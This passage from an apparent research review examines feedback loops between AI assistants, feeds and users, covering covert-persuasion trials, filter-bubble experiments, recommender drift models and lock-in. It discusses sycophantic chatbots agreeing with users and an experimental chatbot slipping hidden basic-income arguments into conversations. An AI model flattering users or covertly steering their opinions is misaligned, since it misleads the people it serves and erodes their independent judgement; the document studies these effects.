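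| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the hidden arguments grew over time. One reason is that people seldom encountered them. Four in ten never saw the chatbot mention basic income, even though the researchers added a news story and suggested questions about the economy when exposure proved low. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

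The estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations even among people who encountered the arguments, so rarity alone does not explain the small overall effect. Some of the influence may have faded before the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the last 24 hours, the estimate for those who encountered an argument was 0.14 standard deviations, though this comparison is less reliable because people chose when to talk and what to talk about.

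In an earlier test on the same platform, paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This shifted their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the effect fades at a steady rate, it loses about 16% each week. The effects of equally strong weekly pushes would then add up, like trips round a loop, to about six times that of a single push. Slow influence can therefore accumulate, but only up to a limit that depends on how often the pushes come and how fast they fade. People in the main experiment encountered basic income in only two or three conversations on average over eight weeks, too few for much to accumulate.

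The supplement user's case differs because she raises the subject herself every few days, so an assistant that agrees with her doesn't need to bring it up.

Participants whose chatbot argued against them found it slightly more biased, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were slightly less inclined to keep using it. They still trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. In earlier experiments, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and were more inclined to return to them. Arguing against users may therefore drive away the people it is meant to influence, who would be more likely to return to a chatbot that agreed with them.

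On the other hand, opposition has more room than agreement to change a person's mind. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested assistants that tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Trying to weaken their views reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but trying to strengthen them had no detectable effect. This is evidence against rapid entrenchment, although people who already feel sure have little room to become surer. The small effect of hidden counter-arguments is weaker evidence, since Velez and colleagues measured support for the policy rather than certainty.

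### People who choose heavy use

In 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people, who sent more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with others. The researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so heavy users may have differed from other participants before the trial began.

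Participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond what the study required, so the trial cannot show whether heavy use caused loneliness or lonely people used the chatbot more. It can show whether voice had a different effect from text. The trial also measured emotional dependence, but someone can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot without trusting its answers.

Surveys that follow people over time can at least show which change came first. Folk and Dunn surveyed 2,149 people up to four times over a year, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Greater emotional isolation predicted more social use of chatbots four months later, and greater use predicted more isolation four months after that. This looks like a loop, but only the first of these links appeared on a broader measure of social connection. Average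 use did not change significantly over the year, so even if some people were in a loop, use did not rise steadily across the group.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 users of social chatbots and found that those who interacted more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them later (odds ratio 1.95). Use may have created a habit, or the people who liked chatbots most may have used them more at both times. The same uncertainty applies to the frequent AI users whose choices converged more in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

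Kirk and colleagues' trial provides better evidence that an assistant can create demand for itself, because it assigned the friendlier versions at random. After a month, these versions had raised people's interest in future AI companionship by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. However, the trial varied friendliness, and a friendly assistant can still disagree with its user.

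Random assignment gives only the average effect on people who agreed to join a study, and those who would choose heavy use might respond more strongly. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for some of these differences in their three-week trial and found no sign that the main effects were concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice.

### The trial that is still missing

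| Trial | Same people throughout | Rounds | Reliance measured repeatedly | Assistant adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | No | 300 judgements | No | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | 5 conversations | Yes, from people's answers | No |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Yes | 5 conversations | Yes, from self-reports | In some groups, through memory |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | About 20 conversations | Yes, from self-reports | In some groups, through memory |
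| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Yes | 12 conversations | Yes, from self-reports | No |
| Velez and colleagues | Yes | Eight weeks of use | No | No |

Jain and colleagues showed that two weeks of a person's real conversations can make some models more agreeable, but they did not track how this affected the person. A full trial would measure changes in both the assistant and the person. Everyone could start with the same assistant, whose memory would keep updating for half of them and stay frozen after the first week for the rest. The researchers would track how much the assistant agreed, how often people followed its advice and how often they checked it. At the end, they could show everyone the same contrary evidence to see whose beliefs had become harder to change.

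Such a trial would have to be large to detect a weak loop. Suppose an agreeable assistant with a frozen memory raises reliance by 0.2 standard deviations. With a loop gain of 0.24, as in the invented example of the four links, an adapting assistant would eventually raise it by 0.26. Detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 3,900 people in each group. With a gain of 0.5, the adapting assistant would raise reliance by 0.4, and about 400 people per group would be enough. Akbulut and colleagues' trial had about 330 people in each group and lasted five days. Even if either loop could develop in that time, a trial of that size would miss the stronger one about a quarter of the time and the weaker one about seven times in eight.

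## What research on filter bubbles found

Nobody has run a trial that large on an assistant that adapts to its users, but researchers have run several on social media. Feeds and video sites also adapt to their users, so they have a feedback loop too. The internet activist Eli Pariser described it in a 2011 book, *The Filter Bubble*. He argued that when a website uses people's past clicks to choose what to show them, they see more of what they already agree with and less of what might change their minds. They may not notice, because they can't see what the site left out.

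*FilterTube*, Tracking Exposed's study of YouTube after the 2020 US election, distinguishes echo chambers, which users create by finding and sharing only what suits their group, from filter bubbles, which are a direct effect of personalization by an algorithm. The supplement user would enter an echo chamber by joining a forum for enthusiasts. She would be in a filter bubble if she watched one video about the supplement and the site then filled her homepage with similar ones, and changing the algorithm would help only in this second case.

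*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes filter bubbles, which only have to keep showing people their own side, from "rabbit holes", in which the recommendations become more extreme over time.

### A model of the recommender loop

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, modeled the loop for a single user. Her interest in an item, or in a category such as supplement videos, is a number μ. It is positive if she likes the item, negative if she dislikes it, and zero if she is indifferent. In the version they simulated, each round has four steps:

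1. The recommender shows her a few items, usually the ones it predicts she will click.
2. She clicks each one with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−μ).
3. Her interest in an item rises by a small step δ if she clicked it and falls by δ if she ignored it.
4. The recommender updates its predictions.

Suppose she starts with an interest of 0 in supplement videos, and δ is 0.5. She has a 50% chance of clicking the first one. If she clicks, her interest rises to 0.5 and her chance of clicking the next one rises to 62%. A second click raises it to 73%. If she ignores the first video instead, the chance drops to 38%. On average, her interest changes by δ × (2p − 1) each time, which is positive when she is interested and negative when she is bored, so any leaning tends to grow.

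If the site shows her these videos forever, her interest will eventually rise or fall without limit. Both outcomes are equally likely at the start, but after one click, the chance that she ends up obsessed is about 77%. Smaller steps make early clicks matter less. With steps of 0.01, the largest in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the chance after one click would be 54%.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this drift occurs under a more general condition. The user must keep seeing the item, and her interest can't change by more than some limit in a single step. Once her interest is high enough, it must rise on average by at least some fixed amount per step, and once it is low enough, it must fall on average by at least some fixed amount. The example meets this condition because δ is positive. If clicking made her less interested, as it might once she had seen enough videos about supplements,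 her interest would keep returning to zero.

The condition is simpler when interest changes in a straight line:

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a resting point of −b/k. If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially unless it starts at −b/k. If k is below −2, it swings back and forth more and more widely. With g = 1 + k, the resting point is b/(1 − g), which is the formula for loop gain again.

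In this model, as long as the recommender keeps showing the same items, it affects only how fast interest drifts. Jiang and colleagues simulated 5,000 rounds with 100 items, shown five at a time. Four of the five recommenders soon showed only the same five items. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests still drifted, but slowly. A recommender given the user's exact interests caused faster drift than two standard learning algorithms did. Adding some random noise to its choices sped up the drift, because the noise led it to show items that the user reacted to more strongly. The best remedy was to combine a constant supply of new items with continued random exploration, so that no item had to appear forever.

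The third step is an assumption, however, because Jiang and colleagues did not measure how seeing an item changes a real person's interest in it. Interest also differs from opinion, since someone can watch more and more videos about guns without changing her mind about gun laws.

### What people see

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, 14.7% from the other side, and the rest from sources in between. About one user in five got more than three-quarters of their content from their own side. People choose their own friends and pages, so much of this is an echo chamber rather than a filter bubble.

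Measuring the effect of YouTube's recommendations requires knowing what people would have watched without them. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) estimated this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched, while the other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation.

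The accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the accounts that copied the real person. The difference was greatest for the most partisan viewers. In a second experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage, especially for accounts with a long history.

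This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations were not pushing people toward extremes in 2021 and 2022. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm had never influenced them, because the method treats all of a person's choices as their own preferences, even though years of earlier recommendations may have shaped those choices. YouTube had also substantially changed its algorithm in 2019, so the results may not apply to earlier versions.

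### Three months on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 US election, academics and Meta staff changed the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users for three months. Meta could not block publication of the results. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes a trial that removed reshared posts. Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded sources further down the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants.

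| Change to the feed | What people saw and did | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first (Facebook and Instagram) | Much less time on the platforms; more political and untrustworthy content; on Facebook, less uncivil content | No significant change in polarization or political knowledge |
| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Much less political news; fewer clicks on partisan news | No detectable change in opinions, but less knowledge of the news |
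| Fewer posts from like-minded sources (Facebook) | Like-minded share of 36%, compared with 54% in the control group | No measurable change on eight measures, including affective polarization and extremity |

In the third trial, people saw about 92 like-minded posts a day instead of 143. They were more likely to react to or share the ones they did see, which made up for some of the reduction.

Nyhan and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of loop gain. The trial changed exposure by 0.77 standard deviations. For seven of the eight attitudes, the estimated effect was no more than 0.03 standard deviations, so the link from exposure to attitudes had a strength of about 0.04 at most. If every other link had a strength of 1, the loop would amplify an initial change by only about 4%. The researchers could confidently rule out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, which would have raised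 the amplification to about 18%. The loop was therefore far too weak to run away, at least over three months.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. In three experiments, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, some people saw three recommendations on the same side as that video and one on the other, while others saw two of each. A fourth experiment tested rabbit holes by showing people a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The four experiments had 8,883 participants, and sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

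The slanted recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Attitudes mostly stayed the same, except in one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 points to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

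These null results are less surprising given how little the viewing changed. A shift of six to 12 percentage points over four choices is only a quarter to half of a video. The videos could persuade people, since moderates in the fourth experiment who watched a conservative sequence ended up with different views from those who watched a liberal one. The recommendations had little effect partly because people who were free to choose still watched a mixture of conservative and liberal videos.

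### Two trials that changed attitudes

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed, so the trial could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

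Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither change affected affective polarization or which party people identified with.

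The accounts that people followed may explain why the effects were so lopsided. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations, and people who switched to it began following more accounts run by conservative activists. People who switched it off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see many of the same posts. The people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the other participants in ways the researchers could not measure.

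The algorithm only partly created a filter bubble. It favoured activists from each user's own side, but it also raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats and Republicans alike. The shift in attitudes seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, the parties moved further apart on these issues even though their dislike of each other did not grow.

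The other trial changed attitudes by altering how much hostile political content people saw. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving these posts down in some participants' feeds and adding more of them to others'. Most participants did not notice any effect on their experience of X.

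The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* found that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, while people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees cooler. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals at least three years of the long-term trend in American politics. Some of the effect may have been a passing mood. In short surveys that the extension put into the feed, seeing fewer hostile posts had a larger effect, at 3.24 degrees, and changes in anger and sadness showed up there but not in the survey after the trial.

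The Facebook trial on like-minded sources reduced people's exposure to uncivil posts by only slightly more than one a day, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved a median of 22 hostile posts a day lower in people's feeds. The platforms and definitions differ, but seeing hostility toward opponents seems to affect people's feelings about those opponents more than seeing agreement with their own side does.

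### How far the null results go

Three months may be too short for a feed to change anyone's mind. If a feed's influence fades by a fixed share f each week, a trial of n weeks reveals this much of its eventual effect:

share revealed = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If influence fades by 16% a week, as it did in Velez and colleagues' earlier test, a three-month trial would reveal 90% of the full effect. But if it fades by only 1% a week, as it might for party loyalties that people have held for decades, the trial would reveal 12%. An apparent effect of 0.03 standard deviations could eventually grow to about 0.25. The same formula applies when researchers remove content, because its earlier influence has to fade before they can see a difference.

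Earlier exposure is a more serious problem. Almost everyone in the Facebook trials had already used the algorithmic feed, so the trials tested whether removing its influence would reverse its earlier effects. The X trial suggests that it may not, since the algorithm can leave people following different accounts. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that their change's effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against a large build-up over the years. They also point out that showing people more like-minded content might polarize them more than showing them less would depolarize them.

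All of these trials changed one platform for scattered individuals, while their friends, their television and the people writing the posts stayed the same. If everyone's feed became less hostile, politicians and activists might write differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments held the supply of videos fixed. A trial on individuals could also underestimate a feed's effect if people found the missing content elsewhere, but Nyhan and colleagues found no sizeable change in reported use of like-minded media outside Facebook.

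Average results can also hide strong effects on a few people. If 1% of users moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would change by 0.01 standard deviations, about half the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could reliably detect. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, so 1% would be 2.3 million people. Nyhan and colleagues tested 272 effects in subgroups and found none significant, but they defined the subgroups by characteristics such as ideology and digital literacy, which may not identify the most vulnerable people.

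### Feeds and assistants

An assistant differs from a feed in several ways that affect which of these results apply to it.

| | Feed | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the exchange | The platform offers posts as the user scrolls | The user asks a question |
| Source of the content | Other people's posts, which the platform selects and ranks | Answers that the assistant composes |
| How it learns the user's views | It infers them from clicks and follows | The user often states them, and can argue back |
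| Visible disagreement | Opposing posts and comments | Usually none, unless the assistant raises it |
| What companies optimize | Mainly clicks, viewing time and other engagement | Ratings of answers, along with accuracy and other goals |

An assistant can expose a user to much more of a subject than a feed can, because the user starts the exchange. For the median Facebook user, only about 7% of content was political. If that share applied to the 51 like-minded posts a day that Nyhan and colleagues removed, only three or four of them were about politics. When the supplement user asks her assistant about the supplement, the whole answer is about it. But political subjects may seldom come up, just as basic income seldom did in Velez and colleagues' trial. Assistants may therefore have similarly small effects on political attitudes, but we may learn little from the feed studies about subjects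 that people raise repeatedly, such as their health or a difficult relationship.

A feed also depends on what other people have written. When Nyhan and colleagues moved like-minded posts down, most of the increase in other content came from politically mixed sources, because few people follow many political opponents. An assistant, by contrast, can write a new argument for any opinion, tailored to the supplement user's dose and sleep diary. This undermines the main remedy in Jiang and colleagues' model, adding new items, because every answer is new but could still reach the same conclusion.

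Dialogue makes an assistant more influential than a feed. When the supplement user raises an objection, the assistant can answer it, while a feed would just show her another general video. In Velez and colleagues' trial, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions sharply. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, conversations with an ordinary assistant brought people's choices closer together. The weak effects of feeds are therefore poor evidence that conversations have weak effects, and they don't show which way a conversation will push someone.

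An assistant that answers politely is unlikely to fill someone's day with attacks on the other party, so the result of the re-ranking trial probably doesn't carry over. If assistants cause harm, it is more likely to be entrenchment than hatred of opponents. But nobody else can object in a private chat, whereas someone on a video site might comment that the supplement did nothing for them.

What companies optimize for affects how hard the problem is to fix. Posts in X's algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so the algorithm favoured engaging content. Yet moving hostile posts down had no measurable effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts, so a platform could perhaps do this with little loss of engagement. Reducing sycophancy may lower users' approval of an assistant somewhat, as it did in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval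 Gap*.

Users' own choices probably matter with AI assistants too. Partisan viewers on YouTube watched more partisan videos than the algorithm would have chosen for them, and people who want an assistant to agree with them can ask leading questions. Training an assistant to be neutral would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Switching on X's algorithm had a lasting effect, and an assistant's memory might have a similar one. If a company retrained its assistant to agree less, but the memory still recorded that the supplement user believes in the supplement, the answers she gets might change less than other people's. YouTube's sidebar recommendations changed after about 30 videos, which suggests that the influence of past behavior doesn't have to last.

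Finally, X's algorithm pushed users of both parties toward conservative content. A widely used assistant with its own lean could also push all its users in one direction. That could moderate people's views, as some analyses of chatbots suggest, or contribute to lock-in if the assistant then learned from the opinions it had helped create.

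## Models of whole populations

An assistant that gives everyone the same answer tends to bring people's views together, while one that mirrors each user's view can keep them apart. In the earlier supplement example, believers and sceptics stayed 20 minutes apart when the assistant repeated each user's own estimate, but almost agreed after it told everyone "ten minutes". A shared assistant would give that answer if it averaged the two groups' estimates, whether or not the supplement worked.

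Real assistants are partly shared and partly personalized. A company trains one model on data from many users, and the assistant's memory then adapts its answers to each user. Mathematical models of whole populations isolate the effect of each part, and some also show whether the view that people converge on is right.

### Tailored messages

Michaud and Jansson (2026), in *Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model*, describe two groups whose opinions lie between −1 and 1. Each group hears a message that mixes everyone's average opinion with its own:

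message = (1 − τ) × average opinion + τ × group's own opinion

The amount of tailoring is τ. Each group then moves toward tanh(β × message), where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps opinions within the scale and β is the strength of the message's effect. With β = 2, a mild message moves a group toward an opinion about twice as strong as the message itself.

If the groups start equally far from the middle on opposite sides, the average opinion is 0, and each group hears only a weakened version of its own view. The gap can last only if βτ is above 1. With β = 2, it disappears when τ is 0.25, but when τ is 0.75 the groups can settle at about 0.86 and −0.86. Between τ = 0.5 and about 0.62, a split is possible but unstable, because a slight shift in the average opinion moves both groups to the same side. Above 0.62, both a split and a consensus are stable, so the outcome depends on where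 people started.

When β is 1 or less, no amount of tailoring can keep the groups apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's formula similarly implies that views move apart only if an assistant exaggerates what each user already thinks.

Tailoring can also improve accuracy. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) reports an experiment that gave each person in a social network a personalized, fact-oriented bot. People saw their bot's response to true and false statements alongside other people's views, and the connections between people shifted in a way that favoured accuracy. An assistant that adapts its explanation, but not its conclusion, to the supplement user would probably not add to polarization.

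### Rival assistants with different users

People with different politics can also choose different assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. If each company then trained its assistant on its own users' feedback, the assistants could become less alike and attract audiences that differ even more.

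To test the training step, the researchers took pairs of identical models and trained one on feedback from simulated users who were 90% Democrats and the other on feedback from users who were 90% Republicans. They then asked both models 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, and the paired models gave different answers to 12% to 41% of them, depending on the type of model. Random variation in training could explain some of these differences, but they leaned in the expected political direction in every run. In a smaller test, pooling all the feedback cut the share of different answers from 31.9% to 3.8%.

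The researchers then simulated 5,000 users and four assistants. Small initial differences grew, and the assistants' starting positions almost completely determined their final ones (correlation 0.974). But this happened only if users cared enough about political fit and the assistants learned enough from feedback to overcome a pull toward a shared baseline. Some estimates from the human experiment meet these conditions and others don't. The 90% split was deliberately stronger than in real markets, and nobody has tested whether users would notice the differences the training produced.

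A single assistant trained on pooled feedback can still divide its users. In an exploratory test, Törnberg and colleagues trained one model on balanced feedback that stated each user's party. The model then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of new questions, though another model hardly did so.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A shared assistant carries a different risk, called lock-in, in which a whole population settles on one view that new evidence no longer dislodges. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how this could happen even if everyone keeps collecting good evidence. Each round has four steps:

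1. Every user makes a private observation of some quantity, such as the minutes of sleep that a supplement adds. Each observation has a random error.
2. Users tell the assistant what they believe and how sure they are.
3. The assistant combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone.
4. Each user combines the report with her own observations, as though it were independent evidence.

A trust matrix records how much weight each participant gives to the others. With two users, it looks like this:

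| | Weight on assistant | Weight on user A | Weight on user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0 | λ₁ | λ₁ |
| User A | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |
| User B | λ₂ | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 1 means counting the other's stated confidence in full, and a weight of 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. The users give each other a weight of 0 because they never talk to one another.

The mistake is in step 4, because the assistant's report already includes the user's own belief. Suppose 100 users have each recorded one night's sleep, and both weights are 0.1. The assistant counts a tenth of a night from each user, or ten nights. Each user then counts a tenth of those ten nights, or one night. She now believes she has two nights of evidence, and she reports both to the assistant in the next round.

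The loop gain is therefore the number of users multiplied by both weights. Qiu and colleagues write the threshold as

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

where N counts the users and the assistant. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 are exactly at the threshold. With a million users, weights of 0.001 would be enough. With just one user, λ₁λ₂ has to exceed 1, so either she or the assistant must give the other's belief more weight than its stated confidence deserves.

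Below the threshold, everyone eventually learns the truth, and the assistant can be very useful. Suppose the gain is 0.9, there are 100 users, and the assistant has no evidence of its own. Each user's estimate then becomes about as accurate as if she had recorded 50 times as many nights, but she is only as confident as if she had recorded 10 times as many, so she is underconfident.

Above the threshold, the evidence people think they have grows exponentially, while real evidence arrives at a steady rate. The assistant and its users have counted the oldest observations most often, so those carry the most weight. With a gain of 1.1 and one new night per pass through the loop, the first 24 nights supply about 90% of the weight, however long the process continues. If the manufacturer changed the formula after a year and the supplement stopped working, users' beliefs would hardly change.

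### How serious the threshold is

According to the theorem, a population above the threshold is certain to lock in a false belief, but "false" only means not exactly right. Suppose a typical night's reading is off by an hour and the errors are independent. With 100 users and a gain of 1.1, the population would lock in an estimate that is typically off by only about 1.3 minutes. Lock-in does more damage when the early evidence shares a bias and better evidence comes later. For example, if everyone sleeps better at first because they expect to, a careful trial two years later should correct their estimates, but in a population above the threshold the estimates would barely change.

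The threshold also seems easy to cross with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group gets larger. A poll of five million strangers may influence someone less than a conversation with five friends. If an assistant reduced its weight on each user in proportion to the number of users, the whole user base would count as much as one person. The number of users would then cancel out of the formula, and lock-in would again need a weight above 1 somewhere in the loop.

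Nobody has measured these weights for a real assistant, but *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) hints at their relative size within a conversation. People who discussed a motion with a standard chatbot changed their opinions by only 0.12 points more than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot's stance, however, moved clearly toward theirs. This suggests that the assistant influences users' opinions less than users influence its stance, though a model changing its stance in a chat is very different from a company retraining it.

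Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. That is possible, but under their formula each small one would be harder to sustain. Even if an assistant repeats a user's belief at full strength and the user accepts it at full strength, the pair only just reaches the threshold for lock-in. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an assistant learns from sources other than its users, either of which could make lock-in less likely.

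### A simulation in words

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 language-model agents that held opinions in ordinary sentences. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum:

- whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016
- whether population decline is good for future generations
- whether *Citizens United*, a US Supreme Court ruling on campaign spending, was the worst thing to happen to American politics
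- whether people will remember Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals because she did not retire

In each round, an "authority" read all the agents' opinions and issued a combined statement. The agents, who believed the authority was an expert, then revised their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust it. Both the agents and the authority ran on GPT-4.1-Nano.

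Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. On Ginsburg, the agents started in two camps with an average near the middle. After 200 rounds, almost all were around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some agents reversed their views completely, while others added qualifications.

Simple averaging would have left the Ginsburg agents near the middle, so something else pushed them to one side. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cause is language models' tendency to favour popular beliefs, but it could also be GPT-4.1-Nano's own opinions. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that groups of agents usually reach a consensus that depends little on their initial opinions and more on the topic and the model's biases. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of agents moved toward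 a particular opinion on each topic, often close to the one the model gave when it had no assigned view. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) found that disagreement fell in every model's population, but the pattern varied, and Claude Sonnet 5's agents moved toward one extreme. The Ginsburg simulation is therefore weak evidence about people. It also never gave the agents new evidence, so it didn't test whether facts could undo their convergence.

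*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that put real people into such a network. The topic was whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Participants saw statements from neighbouring positions in a grid of 25, chose the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it for the next participants. After eight rounds, polarization (the variance of opinions scored −1, 0 or 1) was 0.45 with humans only and 0.20 when half the participants were copies of Grok. Each of these two versions ran only once, and people were trying to represent the group's opinion instead of their own. Gaubert and colleagues call the results preliminary.

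### Signs of lost diversity in real chats

If shared assistants are making people think alike, the ideas in people's messages should become less varied. Qiu and colleagues looked for this in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year. They used a language model to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the text and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They measured diversity mainly by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be on the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

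They tested two predictions:

- **Diversity falls over time.** On the main measure it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- **The trend turns downward when a new version arrives.** This happened on the main measure at all three version changes in the data. For one of the three, most of the other measures showed no clear change, and one pointed weakly the other way.

The second prediction is more informative because gradual changes, such as new kinds of people joining the site, shouldn't suddenly change the trend on the day of an update. But a new version may also be better at certain tasks, so people may ask it different questions. The researchers therefore followed the most active 1% of users over time. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

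Qiu and colleagues describe this as early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. They also suggest that diversity may have risen in some cases because people learned to use the models for more things. The measure is also limited because it counts what people write about, which may differ from what they believe. For example, people who all ask about immigration could hold very different opinions on it.

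### Retraining and unequal influence

Even without lock-in, a shared assistant can give some people too much influence over the consensus. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each receive one piece of evidence and then repeatedly average their views with those of their contacts. An assistant trains on everyone's current beliefs, and its output becomes one more view for them to average in. Everyone always ends up agreeing, so the paper examines how close the consensus comes to the best estimate, which weights everyone's original evidence equally.

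Suppose two-thirds of people belong to a majority group, and everyone is ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Without an assistant, the majority's evidence gets 78% of the weight in the final consensus, when it should get 67%. The table applies the paper's formula to an assistant that weights everyone's beliefs equally. Fast retraining replaces 90% of the assistant's previous output each round, and slow retraining replaces 10%.

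| Weight that people give the assistant | Majority's influence, fast retraining | Majority's influence, slow retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in both groups | 71% | 68% |
| 0.9 in the majority, 0.1 in the minority | 55% | 63% |
| 0.1 in the majority, 0.9 in the minority | 83% | 74% |

With slow retraining, the assistant brings influence closer to 67% in all three cases. With fast retraining, it helps when both groups rely on it equally, but it does slightly more harm than good in the second row and clearly more harm than good in the third. The group that relies less on the assistant keeps its own views in circulation, and a quickly retrained assistant passes them on to the group that relies on it more.

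Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If retraining is faster than some threshold, essentially no choice of training weights improves on having no assistant across the full range of segregation and reliance they consider, though some choices do if retraining is slower. A company rarely knows who talks to whom or how much each group relies on its assistant, so it can't simply pick the weights that suit its situation.

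Giving the minority extra weight is an unreliable remedy. In the model, it can help when segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when the groups mix freely and makes matters worse when they hardly mix. Giving the majority too much weight always does harm. With a two-thirds majority, the harm begins once the majority's beliefs make up more than 80% of the training weight.

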